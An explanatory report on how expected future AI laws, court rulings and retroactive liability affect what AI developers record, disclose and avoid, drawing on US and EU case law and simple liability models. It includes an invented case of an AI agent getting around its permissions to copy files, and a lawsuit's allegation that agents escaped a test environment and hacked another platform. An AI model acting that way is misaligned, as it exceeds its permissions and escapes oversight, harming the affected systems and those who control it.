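# How expected future AI rules and retroactive liability shape what developers record, disclose and avoid

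## What does it mean to act under rules that have not been written?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions now that courts, regulators and legislators may judge years later, sometimes under laws not yet drafted. Chemical manufacturers were in a similar position before modern environmental law, as were internet companies before modern privacy law. The European Union and three US states have already passed laws for the companies that train the most capable models. Much else is undecided, especially how careful a developer must be and who pays when an AI system causes harm. A developer that expects to be judged later may write down more or less than it otherwise would, tell the public more or less, or decide not to build or release some things.

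In an invented case, a developer tests a new AI agent, a model that can use software tools by itself, in December 2026. Twice in four days the model gets around its permissions and copies files from a machine it had no instructions to touch. The engineers adjust the training, rerun the test, see the behaviour less often, and release the model in January. The full logs of the first test, with every prompt and command, sit on a server set to delete them after ninety days. No retention duty covers these raw logs in this case, so someone has to decide whether to change the setting.

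In January this looks like a question about storage costs. Several later events could turn it into something else:

- In 2028 the model damages a customer's systems in the same way, and the customer sues. The logs are now evidence that the developer had seen the behaviour before release. They are also evidence that it tried to fix the problem.
- A federal prosecutor opens an inquiry. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, prosecutors will ask whether a company's records permit a reliable account of the human instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the system itself did. They will also ask companies to justify "zero data retention", an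 arrangement under which a model provider does not store prompts and outputs.
- A congressional committee wants the logs. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), warned clients that incoming committee chairs could send preservation requests at once and would probably issue subpoenas early in the new year.
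- A former employee describes the test to a newspaper. With the logs the developer can check the account; without them it can neither confirm nor rebut it.

The Justice Department's guidance does not require the developer to change the setting. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the Department said the guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no record-keeping procedure. A company that lets its logs be deleted breaks no rule in the memo, but it may have less evidence to offer if it later faces a prosecutor.

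### Three ways a later rule can reach an earlier act

The most drastic case is a retroactive law, which attaches new legal consequences to acts completed before it took effect. Suppose a developer withdraws its model in 2027, and in 2028 Congress makes developers liable for every break-in their agents have committed since 2025. The developer could not have read that rule when it released the model, and by 2028 it is too late to change what the model did. Under the presumption against retroactivity, US courts apply a statute only to later conduct unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

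Far more often, a court applies an existing law to AI for the first time, years after the conduct in question. The developer could have read the law all along, but not known whether or how it covered AI, and a judge's answer normally applies to past conduct too. Copyright is the expensive example so far. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid authors and book publishers $1.5 billion, which *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the biggest copyright settlement in history. This happened without a new AI statute. *Behind the Curtain* also reports that litigation is starting to treat chatbots as products rather than speech. That would probably put their makers outside Section 230, the US provision that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

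Enforcement of consumer protection law, which forbids companies to deceive or cheat their customers, depends a good deal on who holds office. In November 2026 Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas from Republicans, and the incoming Texas attorney general has pledged to focus on consumer protection, according to Morrison Foerster. The election did not change the Texas statutes, but it probably raised the odds that someone would use them against an AI company.

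The third route is a prospective law, one that governs only what is done after it takes effect. Such a law can still affect a developer that released its model earlier, because the developer goes on running the model, selling access to it and updating it. California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially updated version of an existing one. A legacy model (one released before the law's cut-off date) therefore needs no such report until its developer substantially updates it. Illinois goes further by barring large developers, from January 2027, from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Because this duty applies to operating a model, it appears to cover a model trained in 2024 as well as a new one.

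A developer in this position can still comply, change the model or withdraw it when the rule arrives. A developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has fewer options because it cannot recall the copies.

Some proposed laws are hard to classify as retroactive or prospective. On 30 September 2026 several senators from both parties pressed for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of their systems, as Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Suppose Congress enacted this in 2027 and an agent released in 2026 hacked a hospital in 2028. The statute would be retroactive if it penalised the developer for releasing the agent, but prospective if it penalised the failure to control an agent that the developer still ran in 2028. The enactment date alone therefore does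 not determine whether the law is retroactive, and a developer making decisions in 2026 cannot know which act a later legislature will penalise.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Existing law is the route along which the logs matter soonest, and the outcome there turns on a few legal terms.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The person suing has to show that a careful developer would have foreseen the danger and done more to prevent it. A log of the model copying forbidden files is close to ideal proof that the danger was foreseeable. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. A customer suing under strict liability would still have to show that the product caused the harm, but the developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

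Punitive damages are money awarded beyond the loss suffered, to punish conduct such as knowingly ignoring a danger. If the customer in the invented case lost $2 million, an ordinary award under negligence or strict liability would be $2 million. If a jury concluded from the logs that executives released the model knowing the fix was partial, it could add a multiple of that amount. VandeHei and Allen reduce the issue to whether the company "knew the danger and shipped anyway."

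A plaintiff can obtain a developer's logs through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The duty to preserve evidence begins once a lawsuit or investigation is reasonably expected. Deleting logs after ninety days may therefore be lawful in January but unlawful in February if a customer has meanwhile complained of stolen files and threatened to sue.

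VandeHei and Allen conclude from these rules that candour is good for safety but terrible for litigation, since the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They expect companies' chief lawyers to push for blander language, but their newspaper-style column names no company that has adopted it. They also give the defence lawyers' reply that a developer that spoke often about dangers and worked to reduce them can present the same documents as proof of care. A jury's view would probably depend on what the developer did after writing the warning down.

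Criminal law gives developers another reason not to ignore problems. Smalley reports that, under the December guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding knowledge of a wrong. They also have discretion to give a company credit for a compliance programme that failed to prevent misconduct, and early detection followed by self-reporting can strongly support a finding that the programme worked.

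All of this applies after someone has suffered harm or broken the law. Ex ante regulation imposes duties such as testing, reporting and audits before harm occurs, and a company can violate them without hurting anyone.

### The law in December 2026

The binding rules written specifically for the most capable models mostly impose duties before any harm occurs, and they cover few companies. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027, although Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and yearly independent audits start on 1 January 2028. The three state laws define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with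 more than 10^26 computing operations, and they apply most duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework (a document on how they assess and limit severe risks), publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state.

Preparations for the two January dates were still under way in late 2026. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers have to register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

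These statutes do little to clarify how much care the law requires of developers. They require a developer to write, publish and report information, but set no general standard for how safe a model must be. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up. But a developer can comply with all three laws and still not know whether a court will later find a particular release careless.

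The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

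Future law can also take duties away, as one of the drafts would. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not write or enforce laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If a developer prepares for the Illinois audit throughout 2027, such a law could still override the requirement first.

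Law firms disagree somewhat about what the new Congress will do. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda and legislative activity to rise sharply at both state and federal levels. Morrison Foerster thinks comprehensive legislation is unlikely and expects hearings and demands for documents instead. President Trump's message on election night was the single word "VETO". Both firms expect investigations, and Hendrix and Jackson (2026) list those that lawmakers have announced in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. WilmerHale expects committees to ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, which is the information recorded by the logs in the invented case. Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, and notes that plaintiffs' lawyers may use committee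 reports as source material. A hearing in 2027 could therefore provide material for a negligence suit in 2028, even if Congress passes no law.

### Promises and reputation

Developers face two further pressures that are easy to mistake for law. One is the voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 the administration launched the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is its name for AI), and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Their commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

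The White House first published deadlines for the Accord on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should, among other things, ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

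A signatory that has not hired an auditor by December 31 does not violate a statute by that alone. But voluntary promises can gain legal weight. Justice Department officials cited the Accord in their December guidance when they described the internal controls they expect of industry. California has made large developers' own safety frameworks enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company can now be penalized for breaking what it first wrote as a statement of good intentions. WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

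The other pressure is reputation, which can affect developers without any rule or court case. Customers, recruits, investors and voters react to what they hear, often within days. Developers have reason to care, since 57% of voters in the exit polls that Morrison Foerster cites believed AI would do more harm than good. Protecting a reputation can also conflict with limiting liability. A frank account of the failed test might earn the developer trust in January but be used as evidence against it in court in 2028.

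An outsider who learns that a developer kept its logs cannot tell whether its lawyers feared a lawsuit, its executives expected an auditor, or its engineers wanted the data. Only a document, or the word of someone who took part in the decision, can show the motive. It is easier to establish what developers record and how long they keep it, what they disclose of their findings, and what they avoid, whether by postponing a release, staying out of a market or never running a test.

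## How far can a later law or court ruling reach back to what a developer does today?

Legislatures have the least room to reach back in criminal law. The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass ex post facto ("after the fact") laws. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798) the Supreme Court limited this ban to criminal law, and Justice Samuel Chase listed the four kinds of law it covers. These are laws that make an act criminal after someone has done it, make a past crime more serious, increase the punishment for it, or relax the rules of evidence so that prosecutors can convict on less proof than the law required at the time of the act. The Calders lost because their case was civil. They had won a hearing over a disputed will, and Connecticut's legislature had then ordered a new one.

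Suppose that in 2028 Congress made it a crime to release an agent that had got around its permissions in testing. Prosecutors could not charge the developer in the invented case for releasing its agent in January 2027. If the law also made it a crime to operate such an agent, and the developer still sold access to it, prosecutors could charge the developer for operating it after the law took effect.

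Legislatures can sometimes avoid the ban on retroactive punishment by making a burden civil. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court let Alaska place people on its sex-offender register for convictions older than the register, because a majority saw registration as regulation rather than punishment. A law that made developers register their past AI incidents might survive on the same reasoning.

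The ban does stop legislatures from reviving prosecutions that have run out of time. In 1993 California let prosecutors bring some child abuse charges after the old deadline had expired. A grand jury then indicted Marion Stogner in 1998 for acts between 1955 and 1973, when the deadline was three years. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the state could not do this, partly because someone who believes the deadline has passed may stop keeping records that would prove innocence. The ruling does not prevent legislatures from lengthening a deadline that is still running. Most federal crimes have a five-year deadline, so an offence committed in January 2027 could normally be prosecuted until January 2032, and Congress could extend the period at any time before then. A developer that plans to delete its records after five years cannot be sure in 2027 that the deadline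 won't be extended.

Judges have more freedom than legislators to change criminal law retroactively. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man in Tennessee in 1994, and the victim died fifteen months later. Under an old judge-made rule, a killing counted as murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule in Rogers's own case and upheld his conviction. The US Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001). It held that the ex post facto ban binds legislatures, and that a court may change judge-made criminal law for past acts unless the change is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law. Most states had already dropped the year-and-a-day rule, so its abolition was hardly unexpected. A court that wanted to stretch an existing crime to cover a developer whose AI agent broke into a computer would face the same test.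 The test would probably be hard to pass at present, since the Justice Department itself does not treat unplanned behaviour by an AI system as enough for criminal liability.

### When a civil statute is silent

Congress can make most civil laws retroactive if it says so clearly. Otherwise, courts apply a presumption against retroactivity. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994).

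A co-worker repeatedly harassed Barbara Landgraf at a plastic bag plant in Tyler, Texas, and she quit in January 1986. When she sued in 1989, federal law offered back pay to workers whom harassment had forced out, but no damages for the harassment itself. The trial court found that she had been harassed but had left for other reasons, so she got nothing. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, Congress gave victims of deliberate discrimination a right to damages and a jury trial. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the new right covered harassment that had ended almost six years earlier.

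Congress had tried to settle this in 1990 with a bill that expressly applied its damages provision to pending cases. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, citing its "unfair retroactivity rules" as one reason, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66 to 34. The 1991 Act contained most of the same reforms but dropped that language and provided only that it would "take effect upon enactment".

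The Court answered in two steps. A judge first asks whether Congress has expressly stated which past events the statute covers. If it has, that normally settles the matter. The language of the 1990 bill would have been enough, but an effective date alone does not show that a law covers earlier conduct. Landgraf's lawyers argued that because two narrow provisions of the 1991 Act applied only to future events, the rest of the Act must apply to past ones. The Justices found it unlikely that Congress would have decided such a large question indirectly.

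If Congress was silent, the judge moves to the second step and asks whether applying the statute would have a retroactive effect. It would if it took away rights that someone had when they acted, increased their liability for past conduct, or imposed new duties on completed transactions. In that case the presumption applies and the statute governs only later conduct. The Court ran this test on each part of the new right separately:

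- The right to a jury is a matter of procedure, so by itself it would have applied to any later trial, however old the facts.
- Compensatory damages would have increased the employer's liability for what its worker did in the 1980s, so the presumption excluded them.
- Punitive damages resemble criminal penalties. The Court warned that imposing them retroactively would raise "a serious constitutional question" even if Congress had asked for it.

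The 1991 Act offered a jury only to people who could claim damages, so Landgraf got neither.

Under the second step of *Landgraf*, judges can apply a new statute when deciding whether to order someone to stop doing something, even in a case about old conduct, because the order concerns the future. They can usually also apply new rules of procedure and changes in which court may hear a case. If Congress passed a law in 2028 that let judges order developers to switch off dangerous agents, a judge could probably use it against an agent released in 2026. New discovery rules would probably apply too, including to documents written years before.

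The second step also does not settle which past event counts. Justice Antonin Scalia proposed in a separate opinion that judges identify the activity the new rule regulates and ask whether that activity took place before or after the law. Under that approach, the reach of the Senate proposal for developer liability would depend on whether Congress wrote a rule about releasing agents or about controlling them.

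The Supreme Court thought Congress had probably dropped explicit retroactivity as one of the compromises needed to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1991. From January 2027 the United States will again have a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, as it did in 1991, and AI companies will have good reason to ask for the same concession. States have their own presumptions against retroactivity. In California, for example, no part of the Civil Code applies retroactively unless the code expressly says so.

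### When Congress asks for retroactivity

An explicitly retroactive statute still has to satisfy the Constitution. Companies that challenge one usually invoke the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which protects against arbitrary laws, and its Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment. Two cases about coal mining show how much protection these clauses give.

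In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), twenty-two mine operators challenged a law that made them compensate miners disabled by black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. They accepted paying for current workers but objected to paying for men who had left the mines before the law existed, since running a dusty mine had been legal and, they argued, nobody had fully understood the danger. The Court observed that operators had known about the disease for at least twenty years. Even so, it said it would hesitate to approve retroactive liability as a deterrent or a mark of blame, because a company cannot change its past conduct. It upheld the law instead because Congress may rationally spread the cost of the disease to those who had profited from the miners' work. Six Justices joined this part of the opinion, two more agreed with the result, and one took no part.

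The Court has also allowed laws to reach back over short periods. In a 1984 pension case, it let Congress charge employers who had withdrawn from shared pension plans in the five months before a new law passed. Otherwise, employers could have avoided the charge by withdrawing while the bill was pending. The same argument could apply to a developer that rushed out a model while Congress was debating a liability bill, if the law was made to apply from the day the bill was introduced.

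A company defeated retroactive liability in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Eastern mined coal until 1965 and signed the industry's wage agreements from 1947 to 1964. Those agreements funded miners' health care through a royalty on each ton of coal, and the fund's trustees could cut benefits at any time. The industry first promised retired miners health benefits for life in 1974. When the money ran short, Congress passed the Coal Act of 1992, which assigned retired miners to companies that had once employed them. Eastern had to pay for more than a thousand people who had worked for it before 1966, at an estimated total cost of $50 million to $100 million.

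In *Eastern Enterprises*, five Justices voted to free Eastern from liability, but for different reasons. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Scalia and Clarence Thomas, concluded that the law took Eastern's property. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the Takings Clause did not apply, because the law required payment without affecting any particular piece of property, but found that such extreme retroactivity violated due process. Justices John Paul Stevens, David Souter, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer agreed that the Takings Clause did not apply but would have upheld Eastern's liability. A majority therefore rejected the takings theory, and only Kennedy clearly found a due process violation. Thomas added that he was willing to reconsider *Calder*'s main holding, that the ex post facto ban does not cover civil laws.

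Some lower courts have concluded that a decision this divided binds nobody beyond Eastern. Spence (2002), in *The Never Ending Story*, found two factors in common among the five Justices: whether the company could have anticipated the liability, and whether the liability was proportionate to the company's part in the problem. Both favored Eastern, which had left the industry nine years before anyone promised lifetime benefits and had not caused the fund's collapse. The mine operators in the black lung case may not have foreseen their liability either, but their own mines had made the men ill.

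Later courts have rarely extended *Eastern Enterprises*. *Substantive Due Process Since Eastern Enterprises* (Jordan, 2005) reports that courts have uniformly upheld the retroactive liability rules of Superfund, the US law on cleaning up toxic waste sites. Even the cautious reading of the case, which Spence and Jordan share, would mainly help companies with little or no causal link to the harm. A developer whose own agent did the damage is much closer to a mine operator than to Eastern.

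Congress cannot order federal courts to reopen cases they have finally closed. *Legislative Retroactivity* (Laitos, 1997) describes *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that did so. A developer that wins a lawsuit therefore keeps its victory once the appeals are over, even if Congress later changes the law it won under.

### Does a public warning weaken the defence?

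The first of Spence's factors is awkward for AI companies because several have publicly predicted serious harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November, collects examples. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes very badly at about 25%. Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Google DeepMind published a paper on severe harms from human-level AI. A company with such a record may find it harder to tell a judge in 2030 that it could not have anticipated liability.

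A developer who expected AI to be regulated could still argue that it had not foreseen a particular rule, such as a charge in 2030 on computing power used in 2025. Eastern's victory supports this argument. The federal government had intervened in coal mining for decades and had seized the mines in 1946, but O'Connor concluded in her opinion that this history had not given Eastern sufficient notice that it would have to fund lifetime benefits. She also gave little weight to what she called "the few isolated statements of individuals involved in the coal industry".

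The four dissenters in *Eastern Enterprises* did count such statements. They cited the head of a regional operators' association, who acknowledged in 1953 that miners had been "promised and grown accustomed to" health benefits, and a management trustee who described the benefits in 1951 as having no limit in time. The dissenters lost by one vote. The evidence against an AI company would be stronger than theirs, because it would come from the chief executive of the company being sued and from the company's own filing with the securities regulator, both addressing the harm at issue. The statements in the coal case came mostly from industry representatives talking about a shared fund.

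Two pension cases also count against the reply. In 1986 and 1993 the Court held that employers in a regulated field had fair notice that their obligations might grow. In the second case it added that they had no reason to assume Congress would never raise a statutory limit on what they owed. By December 2026 frontier AI is also a regulated field, though only just. A new charge on developers who already file safety reports would resemble the pension cases more than a charge on a company that closed its AI division in 2022 would.

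The constitutional argument alone gives a developer little reason to keep quiet about risks. In the black lung case, the Court upheld liability while accepting that mine operators might not have anticipated it, which suggests that foresight matters least where a company's own operations caused the harm. A silent company also could not easily claim surprise, because it can read its competitors' warnings. Spence raises the similar point that ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already made some toxic waste polluters liable, so a later statute doing the same was arguably foreseeable to all of them. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its main risks anyway. Warnings hurt a developer more in a negligence suit, where they help to prove that it foresaw a particular danger, than in a constitutional challenge.

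No developer has yet had to raise this defence against a retroactive AI statute, so we have to infer from coal and pension cases how courts would weigh the warnings.

### Reaching back without a new statute

Courts normally apply their rulings to past events. Virginia used to tax the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting those of retired state employees. In 1989 the Supreme Court held a similar Michigan tax unlawful, and Virginia's federal retirees asked for refunds for earlier years. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) the Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule to every case still open, even if the events came before the ruling. Laitos contrasts this with new statutes, which judges presume apply only to future events.

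For AI, the retroactive effect of court rulings matters more than the presumption against retroactive statutes. If a state's highest court decides in 2029 that a chatbot or an agent is a "product", so that its maker is strictly liable for defects, the decision will normally cover a model released in 2026. The developer's main protection is the deadline for suing. Product liability is mostly state law, and state courts may limit their rulings to the future, but they do so only occasionally.

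Federal agencies generally cannot issue retroactive rules, but they can sometimes apply a new standard to past conduct when they decide an individual case. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the health department had issued a rule in 1984 that cut Medicare payments to hospitals, and had tried to recover money it had already paid for earlier services. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an agency may not issue retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) concerned managers who bought shares in their utility company while it was reorganising in the 1930s and early 1940s. No rule or earlier decision forbade this, but the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them profit as other shareholders could. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that the first case of any kind has a retroactive effect and that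 the agency must weigh the unfairness of this against the damage of letting the conduct stand.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could use this route against an AI developer. It could bring a case about an AI agent without first issuing a rule on AI agents. A developer is therefore more exposed to a new agency principle set out in an order than to one set out in a rule. But the commission's first order against a company usually carries no fine and mainly controls what the company does next, so the money at stake is often small.

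States can also revive civil claims after the deadline for suing has passed, which *Stogner* forbids for criminal prosecutions. In *Chase Securities Corp. v. Donaldson* (1945), the Supreme Court allowed Minnesota to lift an expired deadline in a dispute over the sale of securities, because defendants generally have no constitutional right to the protection of a time limit in that kind of civil case. New York, California and other states have since opened temporary windows for old sexual abuse claims. Some state constitutions are stricter, and Utah's supreme court struck down such a window in 2020. The revived claims still depend on the law that applied when the abuse took place. A developer that deletes its files after the civil deadline could later have to defend itself without them.

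The remaining route is through old statutes, and plaintiffs are already testing it. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which predates modern AI by decades and prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The groups list five practices as unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

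The complaint asks for an order about future conduct, which raises no problem under *Landgraf*, and it does not depend on any retroactive law. Among other past events, it alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. It also cites the companies' own warnings as evidence that they know their systems are dangerous and cannot control them. It is doubtful that a statute aimed at business practices can support an order to stop a whole line of research, and a judge may well say that the legislature should decide. Even a failed suit could be costly if it reached discovery.

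Developers also cannot escape old statutes by being more cautious. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, filed in September 2026, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google coordinated to slow AI development, to the possible harm of paying subscribers. Antitrust law targets agreements between competitors, so a company that slows down by itself does not face this risk. The same four developers are also defending a suit over going too fast, and no legislature has passed a new law on either subject.

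### The European Union

EU law starts from a similar idea but draws the line more explicitly. A new EU rule normally cannot take effect before its publication, so it cannot change the legal result of a situation that had already ended. Lawyers call such a change true retroactivity. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out the rule against it in *Racke* (1979), a dispute about charges on imported wine. The court allowed an exception where the purpose of the measure demands it and the legislator respects people's legitimate expectations. The exception does not apply to crimes, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars punishment for acts that were not criminal at the time and penalties heavier than those that applied then.

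New rules apply at once to the future effects of a situation that began under the old ones. In *Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), a Polish language assistant had signed a fixed-term contract with a German university in 1992, and a treaty barring discrimination against Polish workers took effect in 1994. The Court of Justice held that the assistant could rely on the treaty for the part of the contract that remained after that date, even though the university had signed in good faith under the earlier law.

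An AI model that remains on the market is a continuing situation in much the same way, so its developer cannot expect the law in force at release to govern it permanently. The AI Act also covers older general-purpose models, with extra time to comply. To make a law openly retroactive, the US Congress mostly needs to say so clearly and have a rational reason. The EU legislator must also show why its aim requires retroactivity, and a court can annul the measure if it fails to.

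### Four invented laws

Suppose that Congress passes four laws in 2028, and that the developer from the first section released its agent in January 2027.

The first law makes it a crime to release an agent with known, unfixed security failures. It cannot apply to the January 2027 release, even if Congress explicitly says it does, and the EU could not apply such a law retroactively either. The definition of the crime still matters to the developer, because if it included operating or updating such an agent, it would cover doing either from 2028 onwards.

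The second gives anyone harmed by an agent a new right to claim damages from its developer without proving fault. If Congress does not say whether the law covers earlier events, a customer whose systems the agent damaged in 2027 cannot use it. If Congress includes language like that in the 1990 civil rights bill, the customer probably can, since the developer's own product caused the loss. Punitive damages for 2027 would be much harder to defend. Harm done in 2029 by the 2027 release is the difficult case, because a court would have to decide whether the law regulates the release, the running of the agent or the injury.

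The third is a clean-up levy, which pays for repairing computer systems that rogue agents have damaged. If Congress charges each developer for damage that its own agents did, the levy resembles the black lung law and will probably stand. Suppose instead that it charges every company that trained a large model between 2023 and 2027, in proportion to the computing power used, including one that left the business in 2025 after releasing nothing. That company could rely on *Eastern Enterprises* to challenge the levy, and its past public statements about AI risk might become an issue in the case. Calling the levy a tax would improve Congress's chances, because the Supreme Court has been lenient about retroactive taxes, at least when they reach back only a short way.

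The fourth requires developers to keep the logs of their safety tests for five years and to give regulators a summary of them. If the developer deleted the logs of its first test in March 2027, when it had no duty to preserve them, the new law could not fairly punish that deletion. But it could require the developer to keep whatever still existed when the law took effect, and to write a summary as a condition of continuing to run the agent.

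The question would be harder if the fourth law also required juries to presume that an agent caused the harm whenever its developer could not produce the logs. A plaintiff would argue that this is a procedural rule and so applies to any later trial. The developer would argue that it adds a new penalty to a deletion that was lawful and already complete. *Landgraf* partly supports both positions, so a developer choosing a retention period in December 2026 cannot know which one a court would accept.

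## How does the prospect of later liability change what a company does and finds out now?

A developer that cannot know which later rules will apply to it can still estimate how likely they are. Those estimates affect how much it spends on safety and whether it looks for dangers at all. The prospect of liability can do harm by discouraging it from looking.

Economists usually begin by assuming that a company cares only about money and treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as a cost of $1 million. Real developers also have reputations to protect and staff who don't want to hurt anyone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article on liability law, Ramakrishnan calls it a mistake to treat AI companies as purely selfish, and equally a mistake to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. The calculations below show which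 way the law pushes a company, though other motives may push the opposite way.

### What care is worth to the company

Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard, such as better containment for an agent. The safeguard costs c and cuts the chance of a disaster by Δp. The disaster would do harm H, the company has assets A, and q is the chance that the law will reach back and make the company pay. A self-interested company buys the safeguard when

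c < q × Δp × min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) means the smaller of the harm and the assets, because victims cannot collect more than the company owns.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point. On average it prevents $200 million of harm, ten times its cost. A company rich enough to pay for the whole disaster would buy the safeguard if q, the chance of being held liable, were above 10%. A company with $5 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it at most $50 million on average, and it would buy the safeguard only if q were above 40%.

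A purely prospective law sets q to zero for harm that occurs before the law takes effect. The right-hand side is then zero too, so the company spends nothing to prevent that harm, however cheap the safeguard and however certain the law. The company still counts harm that occurs afterward. If it is sure that liability will begin in 2028 and half of the safeguard's benefit falls after that date, the safeguard is worth $25 million to the company, which pays for it. If only a third of the benefit does, the safeguard is worth about $17 million and the company doesn't pay for it. A developer that plans to retire a model before the law takes effect therefore has less reason to make it safe.

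Negligence law already applies to US developers, so for them q is not zero even without new legislation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a computer worm that a model writes during testing and that escapes onto millions of machines.

### Harm larger than the company

Doubling the harm to $40 billion would change nothing in the example, because the company would still have only $5 billion to lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It also defeats the traditional remedy for wrongdoers who often escape liability, which is to multiply the damages. If only one company in five ever pays (q = 20%), a court can charge that company five times the harm. For the original $20 billion harm, the bill would be $100 billion, but the company would still have only $5 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that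 liability cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent harm beyond what the company is worth, and that legislators should add ex ante rules.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability does. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other earns more but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the company had been careful if it chose the safer release, and the company would then owe nothing.

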